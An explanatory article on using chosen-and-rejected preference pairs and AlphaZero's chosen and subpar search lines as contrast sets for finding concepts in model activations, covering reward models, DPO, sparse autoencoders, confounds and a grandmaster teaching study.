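# Chosen and rejected responses as contrast sets for finding concepts in language models

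## Preference pairs, contrast sets and how features are read from a model

Developers train language models partly on comparisons between responses. They collect two responses to a prompt and ask a judge which is better. The prompt and its two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected, make up a preference pair. Developers use large collections of these pairs to teach a chatbot to follow instructions, keep a certain tone and turn down some requests.

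Researchers also use preference pairs to find concepts in language models. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the chosen and rejected responses form a contrast set, which is two groups of inputs compared to find what a neural network represents differently. A property that is more common in the chosen responses may be one that the judges like. If it can also be detected in the network's activations, the network may have a concept of it. A concept here is a property that one can state or teach, such as "refuses the request". Chess researchers have made a similar comparison inside the program AlphaZero, between the lines of play its search chose and those it passed over.

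### Who writes the responses and who labels them

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an influential early preference dataset. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out the company's models, with some from the labellers, a team of about 40 contractors hired after a screening test. OpenAI's models wrote the responses, and the labellers ranked between four and nine of them for each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

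These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their instructions for labelling training data put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might do harm. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they make no claim about human values in general.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, split the making of any such dataset into three factors:

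$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two responses, and *y* is the label that marks one of them as chosen. The split is useful because each factor can change while the others stay fixed. A builder can send the same responses to new labellers, or keep the labellers and draw the responses from a different model. The labeller doesn't have to be a person. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes some pairs that a language model judged and others that nobody judged, because the builders decided beforehand which model's answer would count as chosen.

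### From pairs to a score

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Its builders usually start from a language model, remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer with a single output. No labeller ever supplies a score, so training has to recover scores from choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on it too. For a prompt *x* with responses *A* and *B*, it puts the probability that a labeller prefers *A* at

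$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where *r* is the score and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. This is an assumption about how people choose, and it remains a common starting point: *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states it in the same form, with a hidden "true" reward behind the human choices.

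Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point below, which produces a larger adjustment. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their labellers and tested them on the others. The models predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

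The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt, such as ten points for every question about medicine, doesn't change any predicted choice. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent. Pairs therefore carry information about which answer is better for a given prompt, but not about whether one prompt deserves higher scores than another.

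Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), where β is a scaling constant and the log ratio measures how much more probable the response is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference copy.

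### Activations, directions and the difference of means

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, each activation has about 4,000 entries. To read a preference pair, a researcher feeds the model the prompt followed by the chosen response, records the activations at some layer, and repeats this with the same prompt and the rejected response. The model only processes existing text, which usually came from a different model.

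Researchers can use less compute by comparing text embeddings instead of examining a language model's internal activations. An embedding model, built for tasks such as search, assigns one vector to a whole text.

The individual entries of an activation rarely mean anything on their own. Most work in the area instead assumes that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, which Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) call the linear representation hypothesis in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. If this holds for formality, there is a vector *v* such that activations from formal text lie further along *v* than those from casual text. One can measure formality by projecting an activation onto *v*, and try to make the model more formal by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations as it writes.

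The simplest way to find such a vector is the difference of means. Average the activations of the responses that have the property, average those of the responses that lack it, and subtract. With *N* pairs this equals the average pair difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

where *h*<sup>+</sup> and *h*<sup>−</sup> stand for the two sides of a pair. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, obtained vectors for traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence like this. They had GPT-4.1-mini write both a response that showed the trait and a neutral one, and they used the resulting vector both to detect the trait and to steer with it.

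Taking the difference of means works well when someone has written the pairs to differ in one respect, but pairs in an ordinary preference dataset can differ in several. If the chosen responses tend to be both friendlier and more often correct, the difference of means is a single direction that combines friendliness and correctness, and the two can't be separated using that direction alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

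A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to take such mixtures apart. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions picked from a long list. Ferrao and colleagues give a common form. For an activation **x**, the encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

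ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The vector **f** has more entries than **x**, and each entry is a feature, with a matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> that gives its direction. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term increases as the reconstruction gets worse. The second is the sum of the feature values, weighted by α, so every active feature adds to the loss. With a suitable α, most features are zero for any given token, and the activation might be, for example, approximately 2.1 times a "numbered list" direction plus 0.8 times a "cooking" direction, plus a small error.

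Some SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the largest values. The number of features varies even more. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) used 16,384 for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while Movva and colleagues used 32, of which about four were active for a typical pair. Movva and colleagues also trained their SAE on differences between text embeddings rather than on single texts, so each feature represents a way in which two responses can differ. SAEs with many features tend to split one recognisable behaviour into several narrow features, so Bhalla and colleagues group features into clusters before interpreting them.

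A feature is a number with no description attached. To describe one, Movva and colleagues take five pairs on which the feature is strong and ask a language model what most clearly separates the two responses. To test the description, they ask a second language model to mark which response fits it better in each of 300 new pairs. They keep the description if these marks correlate with the feature's actual values, after correcting for the number of features tested. Descriptions that pass are still approximations, so the researchers advise users to look at examples with high and low values before relying on them.

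A token-level SAE gives each feature a value at every token, so comparing responses requires combining those values into one number per feature for each response. In one of their analyses, Bhalla and colleagues use the highest value anywhere in the response. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of response tokens on which the feature is active. If a feature fires at random on 1% of tokens, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tokens and a 98% chance in 400, so the maximum will favour the longer response even though the feature has nothing to do with its content. The share stays near 1% at both lengths. However, with the share, one sentence of refusal counts for less in a long answer than in a short one, though a reader might find it just as decisive.

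### What the shared prompt removes, and what it leaves in

Suppose the prompt asks how to keep a sourdough starter alive. Both responses will be about flour, water and temperature, and both will activate whatever features the model has for baking. Subtract one from the other and most of that disappears. As an idealisation, one can write the representation of response *y* to prompt *x* as

$$h(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

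with a part due to the prompt, a part due to the response, and a part due to the combination. The pair difference contains no *a*(*x*), for the same reason that a bonus for medical questions drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Had the researcher instead compared praised answers from a cooking forum with panned answers from a legal one, the strongest "preferred" feature might well have been bread.

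The subtraction removes most of the topic but not all of it, since one response may digress, for example into the history of yeast. The term *c*(*x*,*y*) also remains, as it should, because "I can't help with that" is a different act after a request for a phishing email than after a question about bread.

Two responses to the same prompt can still differ in ways other than quality, most often in length. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* sorts single reasoning texts by reward, and its high-reward texts had a median of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the low-reward ones. A feature that separates those two groups may track good reasoning, or it may only track whether the text is long enough to finish. Pairing by prompt would not by itself remove such a difference in length.

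In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset behind several widely used reward models. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These percentages do not show that annotators liked lists themselves, since a model that formats its answers may also be more often correct. To separate the two effects, the researchers built artificial pairs by having a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one property, then rewrite that version back. Both versions had therefore been through the rewriter and differed mainly in that property.

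The chosen and rejected responses may also come from different models, sometimes by design. For one of the datasets in *Olmo 3*, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote every chosen response and a model with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected one. Any pattern that distinguishes the two models, even a frequently used opening phrase, will then look like a preference. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) avoids this by sampling right and wrong answers to mathematics problems from the same model.

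Statistical controls can help when the study design does not rule out confounds. When Movva and colleagues estimate how strongly a feature is associated with a response being chosen, they include the difference in word count in the same regression. This controls for the part of length that word count captures, but not for unmeasured properties that occur with the feature. They say explicitly that the remaining association is a correlation. They also note that a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause anyone's choice. A model trained on these labels has no access to the annotators' reasons.

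### Three questions in one subtraction

A chosen-minus-rejected difference mixes the answers to three questions, and much of the disagreement over what these studies show comes from running them together.

Whoever or whatever wrote the responses determines how they differ, and one can find these differences without any labels. If no response in the dataset cites a source, labels cannot show whether people like citations. Movva and colleagues call the properties that do vary within pairs "measurable preferences".

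Movva and colleagues call the properties that predict the label "expressed preferences". Identifying them requires the labels, because the same kind of difference can be rewarded in one dataset and penalised in another. For example, annotators of one dataset in their study preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while users' votes in another went strongly against refusals.

A feature describes the model whose vectors the researcher used to find it. A feature found in text embeddings belongs to the embedding model, and a language model later trained on the same pairs may distinguish the responses by different features. A direction found inside a language model shows that this model's activations separate the two groups of text, but not that the labellers cared about the difference or that the model uses it when it generates text.

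A model trained to imitate labellers can still favour different properties from those people favour. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the properties exaggerated in their artificial pairs correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). Using that reward model's choices as a proxy for human preferences would therefore have given the wrong sign for the correlation.

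### Four pairs, worked through

An invented example with four preference pairs and three features shows how averaging affects such data. For each pair, we subtract each feature's value on the rejected response from its value on the chosen one.

| Feature | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Mean | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | +2 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0.71 |
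| Refusal | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Cites a source | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column divides each mean by the sample standard deviation, which is 1.41 for lists, 1.5 for refusal and 0.82 for citations, so that features with different scales can be compared. It would be hasty to conclude that, in this dataset, lists make a response more likely to be chosen, refusals make it less likely and citations make no difference.

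Only the claim about lists has much support, with three of the four pairs pointing the same way. The refusal average comes entirely from pair 3, the only pair with a non-zero difference. The standardised figure doesn't show this, because when only one of *n* pairs is non-zero, the ratio is always 1/√*n* in size, here 0.5, whether the value is −3 or −300. Bhalla and colleagues guard against fragile results by computing each effect separately on two halves of the data and keeping it only if the signs agree. With pairs 1 and 2 in one half and pairs 3 and 4 in the other, lists pass (+1.5 and +0.5) and refusal fails (0 and −1.5). Four pairs are too few in any case. Even for lists, the *t* statistic is only 1.41, and a conventional test at the 5% level requires about 3.18.

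Labels are also unreliable. If a different labeller had picked the other response in pair 3, the texts and their features would be the same, but every sign in that column would flip. The mean for lists would fall from +1 to 0, the mean for refusal would rise from −0.75 to +0.75, and the mean for citations would rise from 0 to +0.5. One changed label in four is a reasonable assumption, since Ouyang and colleagues' labellers disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons.

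The average of zero for citations can hide opposite preferences. Suppose pair 1 answers a question about drug interactions, where a reference is useful, and pair 3 answers a question about how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer, where a reference is clutter. The labeller cared about sources in both pairs, but the opposite preferences cancelled out in the average. The refusal score has a related problem. After the Linux question, −3 means that the labeller rejected a silly refusal, perhaps triggered by the word "kill". If the prompt had asked for a phishing email, the same score would mean that the labeller rewarded compliance with a harmful request. A developer would want to respond to these two cases in opposite ways.

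Averaging over similar prompts instead of the whole dataset avoids this problem. Wedgwood and colleagues record which features are active on the prompt and compute chosen-minus-rejected differences separately for each of those features. Bhalla and colleagues cluster the prompts and test whether the difference inside a cluster departs from the difference outside it. This also subtracts any advantage that chosen responses have across the whole dataset merely from being longer. Grouping prompts leaves smaller samples, and Bhalla and colleagues' clusters often covered only about 0.1% of the data.

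## AlphaZero: concepts from the lines that search chose and rejected

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than the best human players. Before each move, it explores many continuations, chooses one and rejects the rest. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues treated the chosen and rejected continuations as a contrast set. They looked for directions in the network's activations that separate the two, kept those that seemed useful and new to humans, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

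McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero's network represents many human chess concepts, which they could predict accurately from its activations. But that kind of test needs a label for each position, so it can only find concepts that somebody has already named. AlphaZero's search supplies a different kind of label, which shows that one line is better than another but not why.

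AlphaZero therefore produces both lines, chooses between them and computes the activations. Any concept the contrast reveals is AlphaZero's, and it is an open question whether people also have that concept or could learn it.

### How AlphaZero chooses a line

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The network takes a chess position and returns a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible move, and a value, which estimates how the game will turn out. MCTS uses both outputs to build a tree of moves and replies, and revises its estimates as the tree grows.

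Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the rule by which this kind of search decides what to explore next. In a position *s*, it follows the move *a* with the highest

$$U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the current value estimate for the move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high probability and few visits. With *c* = 1 and 100 visits in total, a move with probability 0.3 has a bonus of 3 before its first visit and 0.1 after 29 visits. By then *Q* matters much more, so moves whose value estimates stay high get most of the visits.

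A rollout is a path through this tree, made up of moves and the positions they lead to. The chosen rollout takes the move with the best estimate at every step, for both players. Schut and colleagues compare it with a "subpar" rollout, another path in the same tree that has a lower value or fewer visits. Both start from the same position, as two responses in a preference pair start from the same prompt.

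### One vector from a pair of rollouts

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps to solve a task, with everything irrelevant removed. They call a concept static if it can be found in a single position, and dynamic if it is found in a sequence of positions. In driving, being on a motorway would be a static concept. Dynamic concepts are supposed to explain plans, and the search for new concepts covers only these.

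To find one, the researchers run the network on each position in both rollouts and record the activations at one layer. Let *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> be the activation after *t* moves of the chosen rollout and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> the activation after *t* moves of the subpar one. The concept vector *v* is then the solution to

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

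The method removes irrelevant information by minimising ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. Like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, this tends to leave most entries at zero. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best overall.

The inequality must hold at every depth, which is stricter than taking a difference of means. Suppose the product with some vector is 4 higher on the chosen rollout after the first move, 4 higher after the second and 1 lower after the third. The average difference is positive, but the vector violates the third constraint. If a concept matters only to the player whose plan it is part of, the researchers apply the constraint only at every second position.

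As printed, the problem has a trivial answer. A vector of zeros makes both sides of every inequality zero, and no vector has a smaller norm. The 2023 text and its appendix state no constraint that rules this out, and mention only a standard solver. The vectors in the study can't all have been zero, because a zero vector would fail the novelty test described below and most of the vectors tested passed it. The usual remedy is to demand a margin, such as

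$$v \cdot (z_t^{+} - z_t^{-}) \ge 1$$

where the number 1 only fixes the scale of *v*. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method has to add something of this sort, and the choice could affect which vectors come out.

Many vectors can satisfy the constraint from a single pair of rollouts. Schut and colleagues narrow the choice by adding subpar rollouts that branch off from the chosen line at later moves as well as at the start. They hope the extra constraints reduce noise and make one vector less likely to mix several concepts. The appendix gives rollout depths of 5 or 10, with the last branching point five steps before the end.

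Even so, a starting position gives at most a few dozen inequalities, while an activation at one of the layers studied has 16,384 entries. With so few constraints on so many entries, some vector will nearly always separate the lines, even if they share no idea. So a *v* that fits the rollouts used to find it is almost no evidence of a concept unless it also fits rollouts from other positions.

Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In the static case, for example, they could require *v* · *z* ≥ 0 for each position known to contain the concept. They report that the method recovers high-quality vectors from little data. This suggests that the optimisation works, but recovering a labelled concept is easier than discovering a new one, because a label guarantees that the examples have something in common. A new concept vector starts from the search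 tree of one position, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their candidates apply only to that position.

### Why the search might prefer one line

The programme assumes that the chosen rollout contains more of the concept, but Schut and colleagues describe two other possibilities. A plan might be prophylactic, the chess term for a move that prevents something. In that case the subpar rollout contains more of the concept, such as losing a piece. Or the choice might be arbitrary, because both rollouts contain the same concepts to the same degree and lead to positions of about equal value.

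They reverse the inequality for prophylactic plans. This changes very little algebraically, since a vector *v* satisfies the reversed constraints exactly when −*v* satisfies the original ones, and the two have the same norm. The optimisation therefore can't distinguish a line that increases the activity of one's pieces from a line that avoids making them passive. Someone has to look at the positions to decide which description fits better.

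Arbitrary choices are a more serious problem because they would produce a meaningless vector. The researchers use the search statistics to screen them out. According to the appendix to the 2023 version, a rollout counts as subpar only if its value estimate is lower by 0.20, its visit count is lower by 10%, or both. This removes near-ties but doesn't ensure that a single concept accounts for the remaining gap. According to the 2025 version, a plan may involve several concepts, although the method looks for one.

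### Where the researchers looked

Most of what AlphaZero's network represents is probably familiar to chess players, so a random sample of positions would be a poor place to look for new concepts. Schut and colleagues took two versions of AlphaZero whose Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, differ by 75 points. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions' policies disagreed on the best move. A 75-point gap gives the stronger version an expected score of about 61%, so the two play at nearly the same level. Their disagreements are likely to come from something learned late in training.

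The researchers chose the layer by comparing AlphaZero's games with games by human grandmasters. They ran positions from both through the network, stacked the activations into matrices and computed the rank of each matrix, the number of independent directions it contains. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, which is in the part of the network that computes the policy, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The rank of the raw inputs was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, at 728 compared with 730, so a greater variety of board positions doesn't explain the difference.

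AlphaZero's games therefore produce at least 412 directions at layer 19 that the sampled human games do not. Schut and colleagues informally treat rank as a proxy for the number of concepts. Rank can overstate that number, because a direction adds one to the rank even if the positions hardly vary along it, and an extra direction may not stand for an idea. The comparison is still a reasonable guide to where to search, and the team concentrated on these two layers.

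### Teaching a weaker network

The researchers next test whether another network can learn something from each candidate vector, and most vectors fail. For each vector, they find prototypes, which are positions from a larger set where the vector satisfies the constraints when AlphaZero's chosen rollout is compared with a subpar one. They randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set.

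The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. It needs to know how to play chess but not know the concept, so the researchers take the latest checkpoint that picks the same top move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then train it to imitate the teacher on the training prototypes by minimising

$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\, \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

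where π(*x*) is a network's probabilities for the moves in position *x*, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the concept is teachable, the student should agree with the teacher more often on the test prototypes, which it hasn't seen.

A student might improve by imitating a stronger player on any positions, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. They tested both kinds of student on both kinds of position. Students trained on prototypes learned the concept's test positions faster than students trained on random positions. In the plotted examples, a student trained for 50 passes through a small set of prototypes reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of ordinary self-play.

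Training on prototypes also helped students on random positions, more than training on random positions did. This may be because the concepts are useful throughout chess, or because the prototypes are just good teaching material, for instance because one line in each is clearly better than another. In the second case, some of the gain would have nothing to do with the particular vector.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues link the figure to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it may partly reflect how often no checkpoint met the rule, as well as how often a student failed to learn.

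### Measuring novelty against human games

A useful concept may still be one that every strong player knows. To judge novelty, Schut and colleagues return to the two matrices of activations and extract a set of basis directions from each by singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a matrix. They then try to rebuild the concept vector from *k* directions of each kind. If *u*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>h</sup> are the directions from human games and *u*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>a</sup> those from AlphaZero's games, the novelty score is

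$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

The first term is the error that remains with the human directions, and the second is the error that remains with AlphaZero's. Because the directions in each set are perpendicular and have length one, the expression simplifies to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i^{a}\cdot v)^2-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i^{h}\cdot v)^2$$

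For a vector of length one, if AlphaZero's directions capture 60% of its squared length and the human directions capture 50%, the score is 0.1.

The researchers use the same number of directions from both sets, since using all of them would favour AlphaZero's games, which have more. They repeat the calculation for various values of *k* and keep a concept only if its score is positive every time. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

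Any positive score is enough, however small. AlphaZero's network computes the activations for both sets of games, so a positive score means that a vector fits the positions in AlphaZero's games better than those in the human sample. It doesn't mean that humans don't know the concept, since a grandmaster might understand an idea perfectly well and rarely get the chance to play it. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because they considered direct judgements of novelty too subjective. Their method doesn't describe concepts in words, and they point out that any description would make a concept sound like ideas that already have names.

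### Four grandmasters

For the last test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, and divided 13 concepts among them, three or four each. This let them test more concepts, but only one player studied each concept.

In the first phase the players solved four puzzles per concept. Each puzzle was a prototype position, and the correct answer was AlphaZero's move. In the second phase they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third phase they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concept was. Schut and colleagues report a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which matches the design if the repeated puzzles count twice.

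| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6% |

The gains are in percentage points. The last one doesn't match its row, since going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of about 9 points, and a gain of 6 would require 7 of 16. In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

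Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The 2025 version reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right, but the standard error looks too small. It would be about 0.32 even if the gains and losses were spread as evenly as these counts allow. With a standard error of 0.32, a gain of 0.85 would still pass a conventional test at the 5% level, though not by much. That test would also treat the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four people.

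The study also had no control group, which is a larger problem. The student networks were compared with students trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no equivalent comparison. A control group could have seen AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then taken the same final test. Without one, the improvement could have come from practice, easier puzzles in the last phase, or learning what sort of answer the researchers wanted. AlphaZero's choices in these positions are often quiet and surprising. A strong player who notices this may start to reject the natural move and look for a stranger one, and so score better without having learned any of the concepts.

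Schut and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2025 version, calling it priming. They think it matters less for players this strong, who look for non-obvious moves anyway, but they say its effect is unclear. In the 2023 abstract, they say the study shows that top experts can learn the concepts. In the 2025 version, they say the results suggest this, call the work a proof of concept and ask for a larger study.

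Another limitation is that only AlphaZero's move counts as correct, so a player who finds a different move of equal strength gets no credit. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is a fair measure of whether someone has picked up its way of playing but a weaker measure of whether they have improved at chess.

### What a concept looks like on the board

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in some detail. The concept seems to involve using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to gain a lasting positional advantage, often by moving one's own pieces to better squares.

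In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 first. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 anyway. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual values. White comes out better because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its starting square.

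In the second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move to d2. Among other things, this prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, although White's king is nearby on b1. The grandmaster called the queen move useful and the pawn push "not natural".

Schut and colleagues concede that what these two positions have in common may not be immediately clear, even though each idea is recognisable by itself. They then built a graph linking new concept vectors to known ones, and found connections with space (control of territory on the board) and with recapturing pieces. Those links fit both puzzles, but they would also fit a great deal of other chess. A player's improvement by two puzzles isn't enough to tell whether the vector stands for a single idea that human vocabulary divides up differently or groups positions that are similar only in the network's representation.

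The failures are also hard to interpret. The players did no better after the lesson than before it on five of the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, some concepts may be harder to teach, and players may have overthought their answers. Each phase had only four puzzles, so a single answer changes the score by 25 points. People might still be able to learn a concept that showed no gain if they had more examples or more time.

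### A follow-up on an open chess network

AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the original analysis, though Schut and colleagues published the puzzles from the human study. Poupart used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, and replaced the separate optimisation for each concept with one sparse autoencoder trained on many pairs of rollouts.

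Each input to this autoencoder joins the activation for the starting position to the activation for a later position, taken from either the chosen or the subpar rollout. Poupart divides the features into a common group *c* and a differentiating group *d*, and adds a term to the training loss:

$$\|c^{+}-c^{-}\|_1+\|d^{+}\odot d^{-}\|_1$$

The first part penalises differences in the common features between the two rollouts. The second multiplies the two rollouts' differentiating features entry by entry, so it penalises any that are active on both. As a result, *c* should capture what depends only on the starting position, and *d* should capture what distinguishes the two plans.

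The separation worked poorly. Poupart trained a linear classifier to tell from the features whether a position came from a chosen or a subpar rollout. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones. Random guessing on balanced data would score about 0.5. (The text says that the common features did better, but the results table shows the reverse.) Many of the common features were almost never active, and 119 of the differentiating ones were active on more than 10% of the inputs. Poupart shows features that seem to track piece protection and rook threats, but says these examples were cherry-picked.

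This is not necessarily evidence against Schut and colleagues' vectors, because they fit a new vector to each plan, whereas Poupart's classifier needs features that mark the better line across many unrelated positions. If one plan is better because it opens a file for a rook and another because it keeps a file closed, no single direction will identify both. The autoencoder may also have been weak, and Poupart describes training a good one as a challenge in this work.

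## Human feedback: features that separate the responses in seven datasets

AlphaZero supplied the lines, the choices and the activations, but with a preference dataset the responses, choices and vectors usually come from different sources. In the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, language models or Reddit users wrote the responses, and annotators or voters chose between them. The vectors came from a separate embedding model. The researchers listed the ways in which paired responses differ, then estimated which differences are associated with being chosen, without having to guess in advance what annotators care about. They released the study as a preprint in October 2025 and added several checks for the version at the 2026 ICLR conference.

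The datasets come from very different settings. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors type their own prompts and choose between two chatbots' answers. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to train a "helpful and harmless" assistant. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators talked with chatbots about values. In the Reddit data, each pair consists of two comments on the same post, and the chosen one has far more upvotes. The study covers PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the data mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models in less detail.

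Movva and colleagues tried to remove prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding questions. Correctness could decide most choices on those prompts, and a text embedding probably doesn't record whether an answer is correct. The results are therefore mostly about tone, style and values.

### From two embeddings to a described feature

One pair in Community Alignment began with a request for elegant outfits for a formal event. One response recommended a classic black tuxedo. The other put sustainability first, even for formal events, and suggested renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Movva and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to turn each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one from the other:

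$$\mathbf{e}_\Delta = \mathbf{e}_{A} - \mathbf{e}_{B}$$

They randomly chose which response was A, so the order doesn't predict the label. They then trained a separate SAE on each dataset's pair differences.

An ordinary SAE represents differences between responses poorly because ReLU turns every negative value into zero. A sustainability feature could be zero because neither response mentioned the subject or because only B did. In practice, SAEs with ReLU learned the same property twice, once for each side. The researchers therefore dropped the ReLU so that features could take either sign. For the outfit pair, a sustainability feature should be negative if the tuxedo response is A and positive if it is B.

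Each SAE has 32 features, and training keeps an average of about four active per pair across a batch. In a batch of 100 pairs, the 400 largest values are kept, so one pair might have seven active features and another only one. The loss also includes a second reconstruction from the first eight features alone, which encourages those eight to capture broad differences.

Movva and colleagues found that larger SAEs had more redundant features and predicted the labels no better. On Community Alignment, though, a 128-feature SAE had 72 distinct features with usable descriptions, compared with 24 for the 32-feature SAE. The responses may therefore also differ on properties missing from the list of 32.

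GPT-5 proposed five descriptions for each feature, and the researchers kept the one that best matched the feature's values on held-out pairs. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18 to pass. The average correlation was 0.33, so a typical description explains about 11% of the variation in its feature. Some of the variation is bound to go unexplained, because the model that checks a description can only mark A, B or neither, while the feature takes a range of values.

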